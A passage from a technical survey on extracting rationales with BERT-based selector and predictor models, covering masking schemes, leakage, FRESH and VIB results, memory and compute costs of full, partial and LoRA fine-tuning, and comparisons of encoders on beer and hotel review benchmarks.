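The formulas so far produce a number for each token. The system must then use that number to hide the token from the predictor, which it can do at several places in a Transformer.

**Zeroed embeddings.** Multiplying each word vector by its mask value is the standard choice in recurrent extractors. In a Transformer, a zeroed position still has a finite attention score, so the softmax gives it some weight. If a rationale covers 10% of the text and all attention scores are equal, 90% of the attention goes to zeroed positions and the signal from the selected words shrinks to a tenth.

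This dilution may help explain Jain and colleagues' warning about zeroed embeddings and frozen lower layers. Trainable layers could learn to give blanks very low attention scores, but if only the top two layers can adapt, the ten frozen layers below them have already mixed the blanks into every vector. Jain and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Soft masks cause another problem with BERT, which normalizes the length of each input vector before the first layer. If the mask multiplies the complete input vector before that step, normalization largely cancels the scaling, so a token with a mask value of 0.1 reaches the first layer almost as strong as one with 0.9.

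**A substitute token.** Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, replace unselected words with the mask token that BERT learned to fill in during pre-training. With soft mask values, they blend the two vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=m_i\,e_i+(1-m_i)\,e_{\text{mask}}$$

At m = 0.84, the predictor receives a blend of 84% "pleasant" and 16% mask token. RTP blends embeddings in a similar way. BERT was at least pre-trained with the mask token, but it replaced only about 12% of tokens there, whereas a rationale that keeps 10% of the tokens replaces the other 90%. BERT's padding token, which fills up short texts in a batch, is another possible substitute. Normally an attention mask makes the model ignore padding positions. Without one, padding takes up attention like any other token.

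Carton and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether a model can adapt to such inputs. They gave human rationales to a BERT fine-tuned only on full texts. Deleting the other words raised its accuracy on MultiRC from 68% to 74%, whereas replacing them with mask tokens lowered accuracy on all three datasets. After they fine-tuned the model on rationales as well as full texts, deleting and masking gave nearly the same results. This fits Jain and colleagues' argument, since the damage from unfamiliar inputs disappeared once the model could train on them. But the experiment used mask tokens instead of zeros and didn't vary the number of frozen layers.

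**Attention masking.** The system can also block attention to unselected positions. With a hard mask, the weight that token i gives to token j becomes

$$A_{ij}=\frac{m_j\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_n m_n\exp(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Blank positions now get exactly zero weight, which solves the dilution problem. The mask has to cover every layer. If it covered only the first, the vector for "delicious" would pass through that layer at its own position, and the other tokens could attend to it in the second. Paranjape and colleagues therefore apply the same mask in every layer and attention head of the predictor.

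Deleting the unselected words gives BERT an ordinary, shorter text. Gradients cannot pass through a deletion, so Gumbel-Softmax, HardKuma and SPECTRA cannot use it directly. REINFORCE and FRESH can, because neither needs a gradient through the mask.

### Masking hidden states and leakage

Running BERT once on the full text, masking the unselected output vectors, and predicting from the rest saves computation but causes leakage. The remaining vectors already contain information about the unselected words. Suppose the selector keeps only the full stop after "delicious". Its vector may carry enough information about the other 144 tokens to predict the rating, and joint training will push the layers to store it there, because that lowers the loss while selecting only one token. The predictor then matches a full-text classifier, but the one-token rationale doesn't explain its prediction.

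High accuracy therefore cannot reveal leakage. A direct test is to hold the mask fixed, change some unselected words and run the model again. If the prediction changes at all, information is leaking. The test needs a hard mask, because a soft one lets some information through from every word.

Sharing an encoder doesn't by itself cause leakage. The FR method of Liu and colleagues shares one but avoids leakage because its second pass encodes only the selected words. Papers are not always clear on this point. One sentence in the description of VIB reads as if the mask multiplied sentence vectors already computed from the full text, but the attention masking in every layer should prevent leakage there.

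Carton and colleagues also use "leakage" to mean that the choice of words can itself give away the label, for instance if annotators mark different kinds of words for different labels. Starting again from the selected words doesn't prevent that.

### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid estimating gradients through the selection step, because FRESH trains its selector and predictor separately. The classifier that reads the full texts, which they call the support model, scores each word's importance. The score can be the attention the word receives from BERT's start marker in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads, or it can be based on the gradient of the output with respect to the word's vector. The extractor then keeps either the k highest-scoring tokens or the stretch of k tokens with the highest total score. The extractor can be this rule or a separate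 BERT trained to imitate the rule's choices.

The importance scores don't have to explain the support model faithfully, because that model doesn't make the final predictions. Training a separate extractor didn't improve results by itself. It does let researchers add human-marked rationales, which helped a little on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC.

The next table compares FRESH, using attention scores, with BERT versions of the two joint methods. All three select the top-scoring tokens. The figures are macro F1 on the classification task, with the range over random seeds.

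| Dataset and share selected | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues with BERT | Bastings and colleagues with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) |
| AGNews, 20% | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) |
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) |
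| Movies, 30% | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |

SST consists of single sentences about movies, averaging 17 words, so a rationale is only three or four words long. The best run of the joint REINFORCE model on SST (0.84) beats the best run of FRESH (0.82), but the joint model's worst run is close to chance for two classes. Joint training could find a good solution, but not reliably. On AGNews and MultiRC the two models perform about equally, although FRESH reaches 0.66 on MultiRC with gradient scores.

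The comparison doesn't test full fine-tuning, because the lower layers stayed frozen in every model. It also puts the two joint methods at a disadvantage. Both tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the rationales to the required length at test time, and the predictors received inputs unlike those they had trained on.

The low scores for HardKuma, Bastings and colleagues' method, call for particular caution. Jain and colleagues kept its original settings. Guerreiro and Martins later tuned the settings carefully and used the method's own rule for test-time selection, which they call critical to good performance. Their version scored 0.80 on SST (range 0.80 to 0.81) using only GloVe vectors and a recurrent network. A BERT version's score of 0.59 on the same dataset is therefore weak evidence of what HardKuma can do. The frozen layers may have lowered that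 score, but so may the settings and the forced length.

### The variational bottleneck model

VIB shows that joint training with BERT can do better than that table suggests. Paranjape and colleagues first tried REINFORCE and found it "quite unstable with high variance in results", though they give no figures. They moved to Gumbel-Softmax and replaced the usual length penalty with a comparison to a fixed expectation. The model selects whole sentences, and its loss is

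$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[-\log q(y\mid m\odot x)\right]+\beta\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\left(p(m_j\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi\right)$$

where q is the predictor's probability for the true label and π is the share of sentences that the rationale should contain. The KL divergence measures how far a sentence's selection probability p is from π:

$$\mathrm{KL}=p\log\frac{p}{\pi}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\pi}$$

With π = 0.2, a sentence with p = 0.2 incurs no penalty, one with p = 0.9 incurs 1.15, and one with p = 0.01 incurs 0.18. A penalty based on a plain count of selected sentences would always be smaller for a lower p. This one also penalizes selecting too little, which discourages empty rationales. On MultiRC, with a target of 25%, VIB selected 26% of sentences on average. With a penalty that applied only above the target, similar to the one Jain and colleagues use, the model ended up selecting 11%.

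The results on ERASER are averages over five seeds. "Capped penalty" is that alternative, trained with the same BERT and the same Gumbel-Softmax temperature.

| Dataset | Full text, task F1 | Capped penalty, task F1 | VIB, task F1 | Capped penalty, rationale F1 | VIB, rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| MultiRC | 0.668 | 0.617 | 0.621 | 0.217 | 0.249 |
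| Movies | 0.910 | 0.818 | 0.840 | 0.228 | 0.275 |
| BoolQ | 0.656 | 0.637 | 0.652 | 0.107 | 0.128 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.521 | 0.447 | 0.463 | 0.051 | 0.069 |

VIB scores modestly higher on every dataset. Since both columns use Gumbel-Softmax, the gain comes from the penalty, not the estimator. Adding human rationales for a quarter of the training examples helped much more, raising task F1 to 0.888 on FEVER and 0.664 on MultiRC, close to the full-text scores.

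FRESH scores 0.94 on Movies and VIB scores 0.84, but the two aren't directly comparable because VIB selects sentences instead of words and reads at most 512 tokens of a review. When Paranjape and colleagues put their objective into the word-level BERT-plus-LSTM design from ERASER, task F1 rose to 0.935 on Movies and 0.656 on MultiRC, about the same as FRESH's best results. They don't say whether they also kept ERASER's setting of two tuned layers. If they did, joint training can match FRESH even with the lower layers frozen.

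## What full and partial fine-tuning cost in memory and compute

Tuning only the top two layers of two BERT-base models freezes 87% of their weights but saves less than 87% of the memory and compute. Frozen layers still have to process every text, and in the predictor they usually have to carry gradients back to the mask as well. Jain and colleagues, who froze ten layers because of limited resources, don't report how much this saved, but the savings can be calculated because BERT's architecture is regular.

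### Memory for weights and optimizer

BERT-base has 109.5 million weights: 23.8 million in the embeddings, 7.1 million in each of the 12 layers, and the rest in a small layer that processes the start marker's final vector.

In ordinary 32-bit training with Adam, the usual optimizer, a trained weight takes 16 bytes of memory, four times as much as a frozen one. The weight itself takes 4 bytes and its gradient another 4. Adam uses the other 8 for running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient.

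Fully tuning two models takes 2 × 109.5 million × 16 bytes, or about 3.5 GB. Tuning only the top two layers of each takes about 1.2 GB, of which the 28.4 million trained weights use 0.45 GB and the 190.6 million frozen weights use 0.76 GB.

Mixed precision, which runs most calculations with 16-bit numbers, doesn't reduce the 16 bytes needed per trained weight. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, breaks down the total: 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for Adam's two averages and a 32-bit copy of the weight. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count. Frozen weights need no 32-bit copy, so they can take only 2 bytes each, which reduces the memory for the partly tuned pair to about 0.8 GB.

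Freezing the lower layers saves 2 to 3 GB of memory. That mattered on the 12 GB cards of 2019, but it is a small part of the memory on a current 24 GB or 48 GB card.

### Computing time

This section measures compute in units of one forward pass through one BERT. In the backward pass, a layer may have to compute gradients for its inputs, which carry the error signal to the layers below, and gradients for its weights, which the optimizer uses to update them. Each kind takes about as much compute as the layer's forward pass. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, derives this for a single N × N weight matrix, where the forward pass and each of the two gradient computations take N² multiplications and additions.

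A fully tuned BERT therefore costs 3 units per text, and joint training of two costs 6. With only the top two layers tuned and a differentiable mask, such as Gumbel-Softmax provides, the count is:

| | Selector | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients for inputs | 2/12 | 1 |
| Gradients for weights | 2/12 | 2/12 |
| Total | 1.33 | 2.17 |

The total is 3.5 units. In the selector, backpropagation can stop below the eleventh layer because nothing below it is being trained. In the predictor, it must continue through all ten frozen layers because the mask is applied to the input, and the selector learns only from gradients that reach the mask. Leaving out this extra backpropagation would give 1.33 units for each model and a total of 2.7.

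With one sampled mask per text, REINFORCE reduces the total to 2.7, because it needs no gradient at the mask and backpropagation can stop early in both models. Each further mask adds 1.33 units, so with two masks the total is 4.0, more than with a differentiable mask. When every layer is tuned, REINFORCE saves nothing by itself, because the lowest layers need gradients for their own weights.

If the system also deletes the unselected words, which REINFORCE permits, the predictor processes only a tenth of the text at 10% sparsity and needs roughly a tenth of the compute. Joint training of every layer would then take about 3.3 units, slightly less than tuning the top two layers with a differentiable mask. The choice of estimator can therefore affect compute as much as the choice of layers, although a noisier estimator may need more training steps.

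Caching is another way to get from 3.5 to 2.7 units. If dropout is off in the selector's ten frozen layers, they produce the same vectors for each text in every epoch, so the system can compute these vectors once and store them. For the appearance aspect of the beer reviews, Liu and colleagues (2025) list 33,782 training texts with an average of 141 tokens. At 768 16-bit numbers per token, the cache takes about 7 GB. The hotel reviews for cleanliness would take about 33 GB. The outputs of the predictor's frozen layers can't be cached because their input changes whenever the selector changes its choice.

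These figures count arithmetic operations. They leave out the output heads, the optimizer's work and the products of queries, keys and values inside attention. Including those products raises the figure of 3.5 to about 3.6 at 512 tokens. A graphics card may also run some operations more efficiently than others, so the ratio of measured times for two set-ups can differ from the calculated ratio.

### Memory for activations

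Backpropagation needs many of the intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. For long texts, they take up more memory than the weights do. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives the number of bytes that one Transformer layer has to keep when activations are 16-bit:

$$sbh\left(34+5\,\frac{as}{h}\right)$$

Here, s is the length of the text in tokens, b the number of texts in a batch, h the size of a token's vector, and a the number of attention heads. The second term comes from the attention weights and grows with the square of the length. For BERT-base, with h = 768 and a = 12, a layer keeps 10.6 MB per text at 256 tokens and 29.1 MB at 512, which is 2.7 times as much.

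The selector's frozen layers don't have to keep any activations, since no gradient passes through them. If the mask is differentiable, the predictor's frozen layers have to keep all their activations except the inputs to their linear layers, which are used only to compute weight gradients. By a piece-by-piece count of the layer, these inputs account for 14 of the 34 in the formula. At 512 tokens, a frozen layer in the predictor therefore keeps 81% of what a trained one keeps.

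The following table combines the calculations for two BERT-base models and a batch of 16 texts, with 32-bit frozen weights and 16-bit activations.

| Set-up | Compute per text | Weights and optimizer | Activations at 256 tokens | Activations at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer tuned | 6 | 3.5 GB | 4.1 GB | 11.2 GB |
| Top two tuned, differentiable mask | 3.5 | 1.2 GB | 1.9 GB | 5.6 GB |
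| Same, with cached selector layers | 2.7 | 0.8 GB | 1.9 GB | 5.6 GB |
| Top two tuned, REINFORCE with one mask | 2.7 | 1.2 GB | 0.7 GB | 1.9 GB |

With 32-bit activations, the figures in the last two columns nearly double. Fully tuning two models at Dai and Goebel's setting of 256 tokens and batches of 32 would then take about 19 GB in total, well within the 48 GB of the card they used.

Anyone who would freeze layers only to save memory can first try gradient accumulation or checkpointing. Gradient accumulation, which Zhang and colleagues used, sums gradients over several smaller batches. It reduces activation memory in proportion to the batch size, with no extra arithmetic. Checkpointing, also called activation recomputation, stores only the input of each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. For two fully tuned models at 512 tokens, it reduces activation memory from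 11.2 GB to less than 1 GB, but it adds one forward pass through each model, which raises compute from 6 units to 8.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* also describes selective recomputation, which recomputes only part of the attention block. This removes the memory term that grows with the square of the sequence length, so activations at 512 tokens take 5.1 GB. That is less than partial tuning needs with a differentiable mask, and it still trains every layer.

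### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the whole encoder without training its original weights. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the update. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while its rank-16 adapter has 24,576. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pre-trained one.

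Rank-16 adapters on all the linear layers inside BERT-base's 12 Transformer layers have 2.7 million weights, about 2.4% of the model. Two adapted models need about 1.0 GB for weights and optimizer, or 0.5 GB if the frozen weights are 16-bit. With 16-bit weights, the reduction from full fine-tuning is close to the nearly eightfold one that *LoRAFusion* (2025) reports for large language models. The selector and predictor could share one frozen BERT, each with its own adapters, which would save a little more memory.

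According to Thinking Machines, LoRA takes slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, because it skips the gradients for the large matrices but still needs those for the inputs. For two BERT-base models at rank 16, this is about 4.2 units, compared with 3.5 for tuning the top two layers. Using REINFORCE can't reduce this as long as the lowest layers have adapters, since gradients must still reach them.

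Activation memory doesn't fall, because training A requires the same layer inputs as training W. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) accordingly identifies the smaller optimizer state as the main benefit. This saving can make it possible to train a model with billions of weights, but for two BERT-base models at 512 tokens and a batch size of 16, it is 2.5 GB out of 14.7 GB.

### Whether adapters match full fine-tuning

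In the most relevant recent experiment, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*) trained a 396-million-weight encoder to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 15 times with full fine-tuning and 15 times with rank-16 LoRA adapters on every linear layer. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 84.6%, and LoRA reached 82.6%.

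They then tried six learning rates for each method and repeated the comparison using each method's best rate. LoRA reached 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. The standard deviation across LoRA runs also fell from 2.0 points to 0.7.

LoRA was much more sensitive to a bad learning rate than full fine-tuning. At five times the conventional rate, LoRA's validation accuracy fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. This sensitivity could be a drawback in rationale extraction, where experimenters already have to search for penalty weights. It also makes older comparisons hard to interpret. Alderete and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues (2023), who found LoRA 1.96 points behind on average across more than 100 tasks, but an unsuitable learning rate alone could produce a gap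 of that size.

Full and partial fine-tuning are equivalent only on texts like those in the training data. At the conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 5.8 points on synthetic prompts written partly to disguise harmful requests. These prompts weren't included when the comparison was repeated with better learning rates.

Thinking Machines reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen language models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning when the adapters covered all the weight matrices, especially those in the feed-forward networks, and the training data didn't exceed the adapters' capacity. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

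In reinforcement learning on math problems, a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attribute this to the small amount of information in a reward, roughly one bit per attempt. Their example run had 320,000 attempts, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights. A selector trained with REINFORCE also learns from one number per mask, so it might need only a small adapter. By the same rough count, 30 epochs on the beer reviews for appearance provide about a million bits, which is more than the 166,000 weights in a rank-1 adapter for BERT-base but less than the 2.7 million in a rank-16 adapter. The argument doesn't apply to the predictor, which learns from ordinary gradients.

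Adapters may not need to be in every layer. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, switched off parts of a frozen 1.5-billion-weight language model to find the layers that mattered for each of 11 reasoning tasks. Adapters on 30% of the layers then outperformed adapters on all of them. The important layers overlapped little between tasks. If this also holds for BERT, always tuning the top two layers is unlikely to be the best choice, although it takes less memory and compute than tuning any other two.

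*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. A selector with adapters might therefore choose different words as the rationale than a fully tuned one, even if their labels are equally accurate.

There is little direct evidence from rationale extraction. Liu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on four 24 GB cards. Full fine-tuning would have needed about 128 GB for the weights and optimizer alone, more than the cards' combined 96 GB. They trained the model on labels, without marked rationales, and compared the rationales it wrote with those of small GRU extractors trained on a single RTX 3090. The extractors add an attacker to the original selector and predictor, which searches for meaningless words that mislead the predictor.

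| Rationale F1 | Llama with two examples in the prompt | Llama with LoRA | GRU extractor at about 10% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.6 |
| Beer, palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| Hotel, location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 36.4 |

LoRA training greatly improved the rationales for beer reviews but made them slightly worse on two of the three hotel aspects. Llama's sparsity isn't reported, which makes the F1 scores harder to compare. Llama generates its rationale as text after reading the whole review, so nothing guarantees that its label depends on those words. The experiment shows that adapters make it practical to fine-tune a large model, but it doesn't test them inside a selector and predictor.

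### Reported hardware and search budgets

For VIB, Paranjape and colleagues trained two BERT-base models on two GeForce GTX TITAN X cards, using texts of up to 512 tokens, batches of 16 and up to 20 epochs. With 32-bit numbers and every layer trained, each card would need about 14 GB for its own copy of both models and its half of a full-length batch, but a TITAN X has 12 GB. The listed settings mention neither 16-bit training nor frozen layers, but the researchers may have used one of these or processed each batch in smaller pieces.

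Yuan and colleagues had far more GPU memory. They trained PLMR, their single divided BERT, on A100 cards with sequences of 256 tokens and batches of 64. Training took 30 epochs on beer reviews and 100 on hotel reviews. Using one BERT instead of two cuts the memory for weights and optimizer in half, to about 1.75 GB.

PLMR saves less compute than memory. Its first seven layers select the rationale, and the other five make the prediction. During training, those five process both the rationale and the full text, so each review passes through 17 layers instead of the 24 in a pair of BERTs. This takes about 4.25 units of compute when every layer is trained. Activations for a batch of 64 take about 12 GB at 16 bits or 22 GB at 32 bits. Even the smaller version of the A100 has 40 GB, so memory was probably not the limiting factor.

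Hyperparameter search can easily take more compute than full fine-tuning. For VIB, Paranjape and colleagues fixed the weight of the KL penalty at 1 but tried ten target shares per dataset, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points. They chose between them by agreement with human rationales. For beer reviews, only the test set has such rationales, so they used it to choose, and the beer results are likely to be somewhat optimistic.

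Jain and colleagues ran 20 trials in each search with Lei and colleagues' method, drawing λ₁ from the range 0.01 to 1 and λ₂ from four values between 0 and 2. With the top two layers tuned, each trial takes 2.7 units per text, so a search takes about 53 units for each epoch of training. FRESH needs no such search. Its support model takes 1.33 units and its final classifier, which reads only 20% of the text, adds about 0.27, for a total of 1.6, a thirty-third of what the search takes.

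FRESH would use only about 3.6 units of compute even with every layer tuned. One search with partial tuning would therefore use as much compute as nearly 15 fully tuned FRESH systems, or about nine joint training runs with every layer tuned. So for joint training, a good first guess at the penalty weights can save more compute than freezing ten layers.

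## What the comparisons between encoders and tuning depths show

Researchers who keep BERT out of their extractors often cite the rationale scores from Chen and colleagues' test with misleading sentences. Chen and colleagues trained only BERT versions of VIB and SPECTRA, with no GRU versions for comparison.

The predictors worked well on the appearance aspect of the beer reviews. VIB labeled 93.8% of the reviews correctly and SPECTRA 95.4%, compared with 68.9% for always guessing the more common label. But the rationales looked poor, with an F1 of 20.5 for VIB and 28.6 for SPECTRA.

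Liu, Wang and colleagues presented an extractor called MCD in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), and largely the same group presented one called DAR in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023). Both papers note that VIB and SPECTRA with BERT score far below a GRU version of RNP, the basic framework of Lei and colleagues. They conclude from these scores that fine-tuning large pre-trained models inside an extractor is still an unsolved problem with unknown causes.

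### What an F1 of 20 means

The comparison with RNP mixes different amounts of selected text. Chen and colleagues select 10% of the tokens, while the GRU runs select about as much as the annotators marked, which is 18.5% for appearance. (Chen and colleagues say they based their share on human rationales in development data, but the standard annotations are longer.)

Let s be the share of the text that the selector keeps and h the share that people marked. F1 equals twice the overlap divided by s + h. The overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two shares, and a selector that picks tokens at random gets an overlap of about s × h. This gives a ceiling and a chance level:

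$$F1_{\max}=\frac{2\min(s,h)}{s+h},\qquad F1_{\text{chance}}=\frac{2sh}{s+h}$$

With s = 10% and h = 18.5%, the ceiling is 20/28.5, or about 70%, and the chance level is 13%. Both are approximate because the marked share varies between reviews.

| System with BERT | Aspect | Selected | Marked | Chance | Ceiling | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | Beer, appearance | 10% | 18.5% | 13 | 70 | 20.5 |
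| SPECTRA | Beer, appearance | 10% | 18.5% | 13 | 70 | 28.6 |
| VIB | Hotel, cleanliness | 15% | 8.9% | 11 | 74 | 23.5 |
| SPECTRA | Hotel, cleanliness | 15% | 8.9% | 11 | 74 | 19.5 |

The ceiling explains only a small part of the problem. On beer reviews, VIB reached 29% of the highest possible score and SPECTRA 41%, while RNP with a GRU scored 72.3 with a ceiling near 100. All four scores are still well above chance, so the selectors learned something about where the relevant words are.

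### Changing the encoder within one method

Comparing one method with two encoders is more informative than comparing VIB with RNP. Liu and colleagues compare encoders this way in the MCD paper for the appearance aspect of the decorrelated beer reviews, where systems select about as much text as people marked. The next table adds the DAR scores on the same aspect. The RNP and FR scores come from the earlier FR paper. The MCD experiments used the small version of ELECTRA, another pre-trained Transformer.

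| Method | GRU | ELECTRA | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| FR | 82.8 | 14.6 | 29.8 |
| DAR | 79.8 | – | 72.8 |
| MCD | 80.1 | 85.2 | 87.1 |

The strongest evidence against simply replacing the GRU with BERT is RNP's F1, which falls to 14.7. Randomly selecting 18.5% of the text would give an F1 of about 18.5, so RNP's score is worse than chance at that length.

Liu and colleagues retrained RNP with BERT for the DAR paper and got an F1 of 20.5 with 15.8% of the text selected. Precision was 22.1%, compared with 18.5% for random tokens, yet the predictor labeled 92.1% of the reviews correctly. If anything, these results overstate how well RNP did, because for the older methods they retrained, they reported the point in training with the best F1 on the test set, to make up for settings they might have tuned badly.

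MCD avoids the collapse by training its selector to choose rationales for which the predictor's output matches its output on the full text. Its F1 rises by 7 points when BERT replaces the GRU. DAR also avoids the collapse, using a second predictor, trained on full texts and then frozen, to check the rationales, but its F1 falls by 7 points with BERT. The MCD scores are averages over five random seeds, while the DAR experiments used only one, so the difference between the two results may partly be due to chance.

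The MCD paper also compares FR and MCD with ELECTRA on all three aspects:

| Aspect | Chance level for FR | FR, rationale F1 | FR, accuracy | MCD, rationale F1 | MCD, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 17 | 18.0 | 86.5% | 85.2 | 90.0% |
| Aroma | 15 | 56.7 | 85.9% | 82.3 | 86.6% |
| Palate | 12 | 11.3 | 78.0% | 61.6 | 85.0% |

FR picks words no better than chance for appearance and palate but does reasonably well for aroma, with the same encoder and training method. If pre-trained encoders were simply unsuitable for FR, FR should have failed on aroma too. The accuracy does not reflect this difference, since it is slightly higher for appearance than for aroma.

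### Comparisons at 10% sparsity

The gap is much less regular when systems select about 10% of the text. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) introduced CR, an extractor that favors words whose removal would change the prediction, and compared it with five older methods, all using BERT-base. Yuan and colleagues report a second set of BERT scores for reviews of at most 120 tokens, which they credit to the same paper. The next table compares both sets with GRU scores from the MCD paper. INVRAT, a 2020 method, looks for words that predict the label equally well in different parts of the data.

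| Method | Aspect | GRU, full-length reviews | BERT, full-length reviews | BERT, short reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | Appearance | 23.6 | 20.0 | 25.2 |
| RNP | Aroma | 37.6 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| RNP | Palate | 24.0 | 22.8 | 29.7 |
| INVRAT | Appearance | 36.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| INVRAT | Aroma | 40.1 | 28.3 | 33.2 |
| INVRAT | Palate | 39.5 | 23.8 | 31.9 |
| FR | Appearance | 52.6 | 23.7 | 31.8 |
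| FR | Aroma | 52.1 | 28.0 | 39.5 |
| FR | Palate | 42.3 | 22.4 | 33.7 |

With RNP, which collapsed badly in the earlier comparison, BERT beats the GRU on two of three aspects when the reviews are short. The GRU leads by 9 to 29 points in every comparison that uses FR.

Much of this pattern may come from differences in who ran each experiment. Liu and colleagues ran FR with a GRU themselves but copied the GRU scores of RNP and INVRAT from another paper, as they did with most of their baselines. RNP may therefore look weak with a GRU because nobody tuned it as carefully as FR.

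The two BERT columns differ by 4 to 12 points for the same methods, so the choice of reviews and settings can matter as much as the choice of encoder. Using shorter reviews doesn't raise the highest possible score. The precision and recall that Yuan and colleagues report for CR imply that people marked about 19%, 16% and 12% of the text in the short reviews for the three aspects, almost the same as in the full set. But the short reviews contain fewer distracting passages. The columns may also differ in the training objective, since the main experiments in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* omit the usual penalty on scattered words and a supplementary experiment restores it.

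That paper is also one of the few to report how much its scores vary. For RNP with BERT, the figures in brackets after the F1 scores are 1.5 for appearance, 4.3 for aroma and 4.9 for palate. If these are standard deviations between runs, a lead of five or six points on palate is weak evidence of a real difference.

Yuan and colleagues also compare encoders directly on the aroma aspect of short reviews. G-RAT, a 2024 method, adds a module that guides the selector away from meaningless words.

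| Encoder | RNP | INVRAT | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8 | 44.1 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| GRU, three layers | 44.9 | 45.0 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT-base | 32.0 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 38.4 |

At first sight this is the cleanest evidence against BERT. The gap is similar for all four methods, at 10 to 15 points below the smaller GRU, and adding layers to the GRU helps, so a larger network isn't harmful in itself. But Yuan and colleagues ran the GRU versions themselves and took BERT scores from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*. (At least the G-RAT score must be their own, because that method is newer than the paper.)

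They also don't state how much text the GRU versions selected, while the BERT versions selected 10%. Annotators marked 15.6% of the text for aroma, so a selector limited to 10% can reach an F1 of at most 78, while one that selects 15.6% can reach 100. Scaling the one-layer GRU score of 41.8 by 0.78 gives about 33, almost exactly the BERT score. The same scaling turns FR's 50.2 into 39.2, against 39.5 with BERT. A difference between selecting 10% and 15.6% of the text would therefore be enough to produce most of the gap, though this doesn't prove that the sparsities differed.

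### The version of the beer data

Switching between the original and decorrelated reviews changes the GRU baseline's score more than any change of encoder does at 10% sparsity. This baseline, RNP without a Transformer, scores 23.6 for appearance on the original reviews with 10% of the text selected. On the decorrelated reviews, it scores 56.2 with 11.9% selected, according to results that Liu and colleagues quote in the DAR paper.

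Chen and colleagues' BERT scores of 20.5 and 28.6 look like a collapse compared with 56.2 but ordinary compared with 23.6. It is hard to tell which comparison is right because it is unclear whether they used the original or the decorrelated beer reviews. They don't mention decorrelation when they describe the data, and they convert ratings to labels in the same way as INVRAT's developers, who used the original reviews. However, the MCD paper lists Chen and colleagues' experiment among those on decorrelated data. Their public code is worth checking before using these scores as evidence about BERT.

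Nearly all the beer reviews with human annotations are positive, which limits what every beer score here can show. According to the dataset statistics in the MCD paper, 923 of the 936 annotated reviews are positive for appearance, 848 of 877 for aroma, and 785 of 805 for palate. Rationale F1 therefore measures almost only the rationales for positive reviews. A selector that marked sensible phrases in positive reviews and just a dash in every negative one would lose only a point or two of F1.

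Accuracy on the annotated reviews is just as hard to interpret. In their 2024 study of attacks on rationales, Zhang and colleagues test SPECTRA on 936 beer reviews, evidently the same ones. It labels 91.7% of them correctly, but labeling every review "positive" would be correct for 98.6%.

### Learning rates and the choice of the final model

Some of the bad results with BERT may come from poor settings. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* first trained FR with a relatively high learning rate, because the lower rate used for CR reduced FR's accuracy somewhat. The researchers later found that FR selects fairly good rationales with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs, and added a note to their results.

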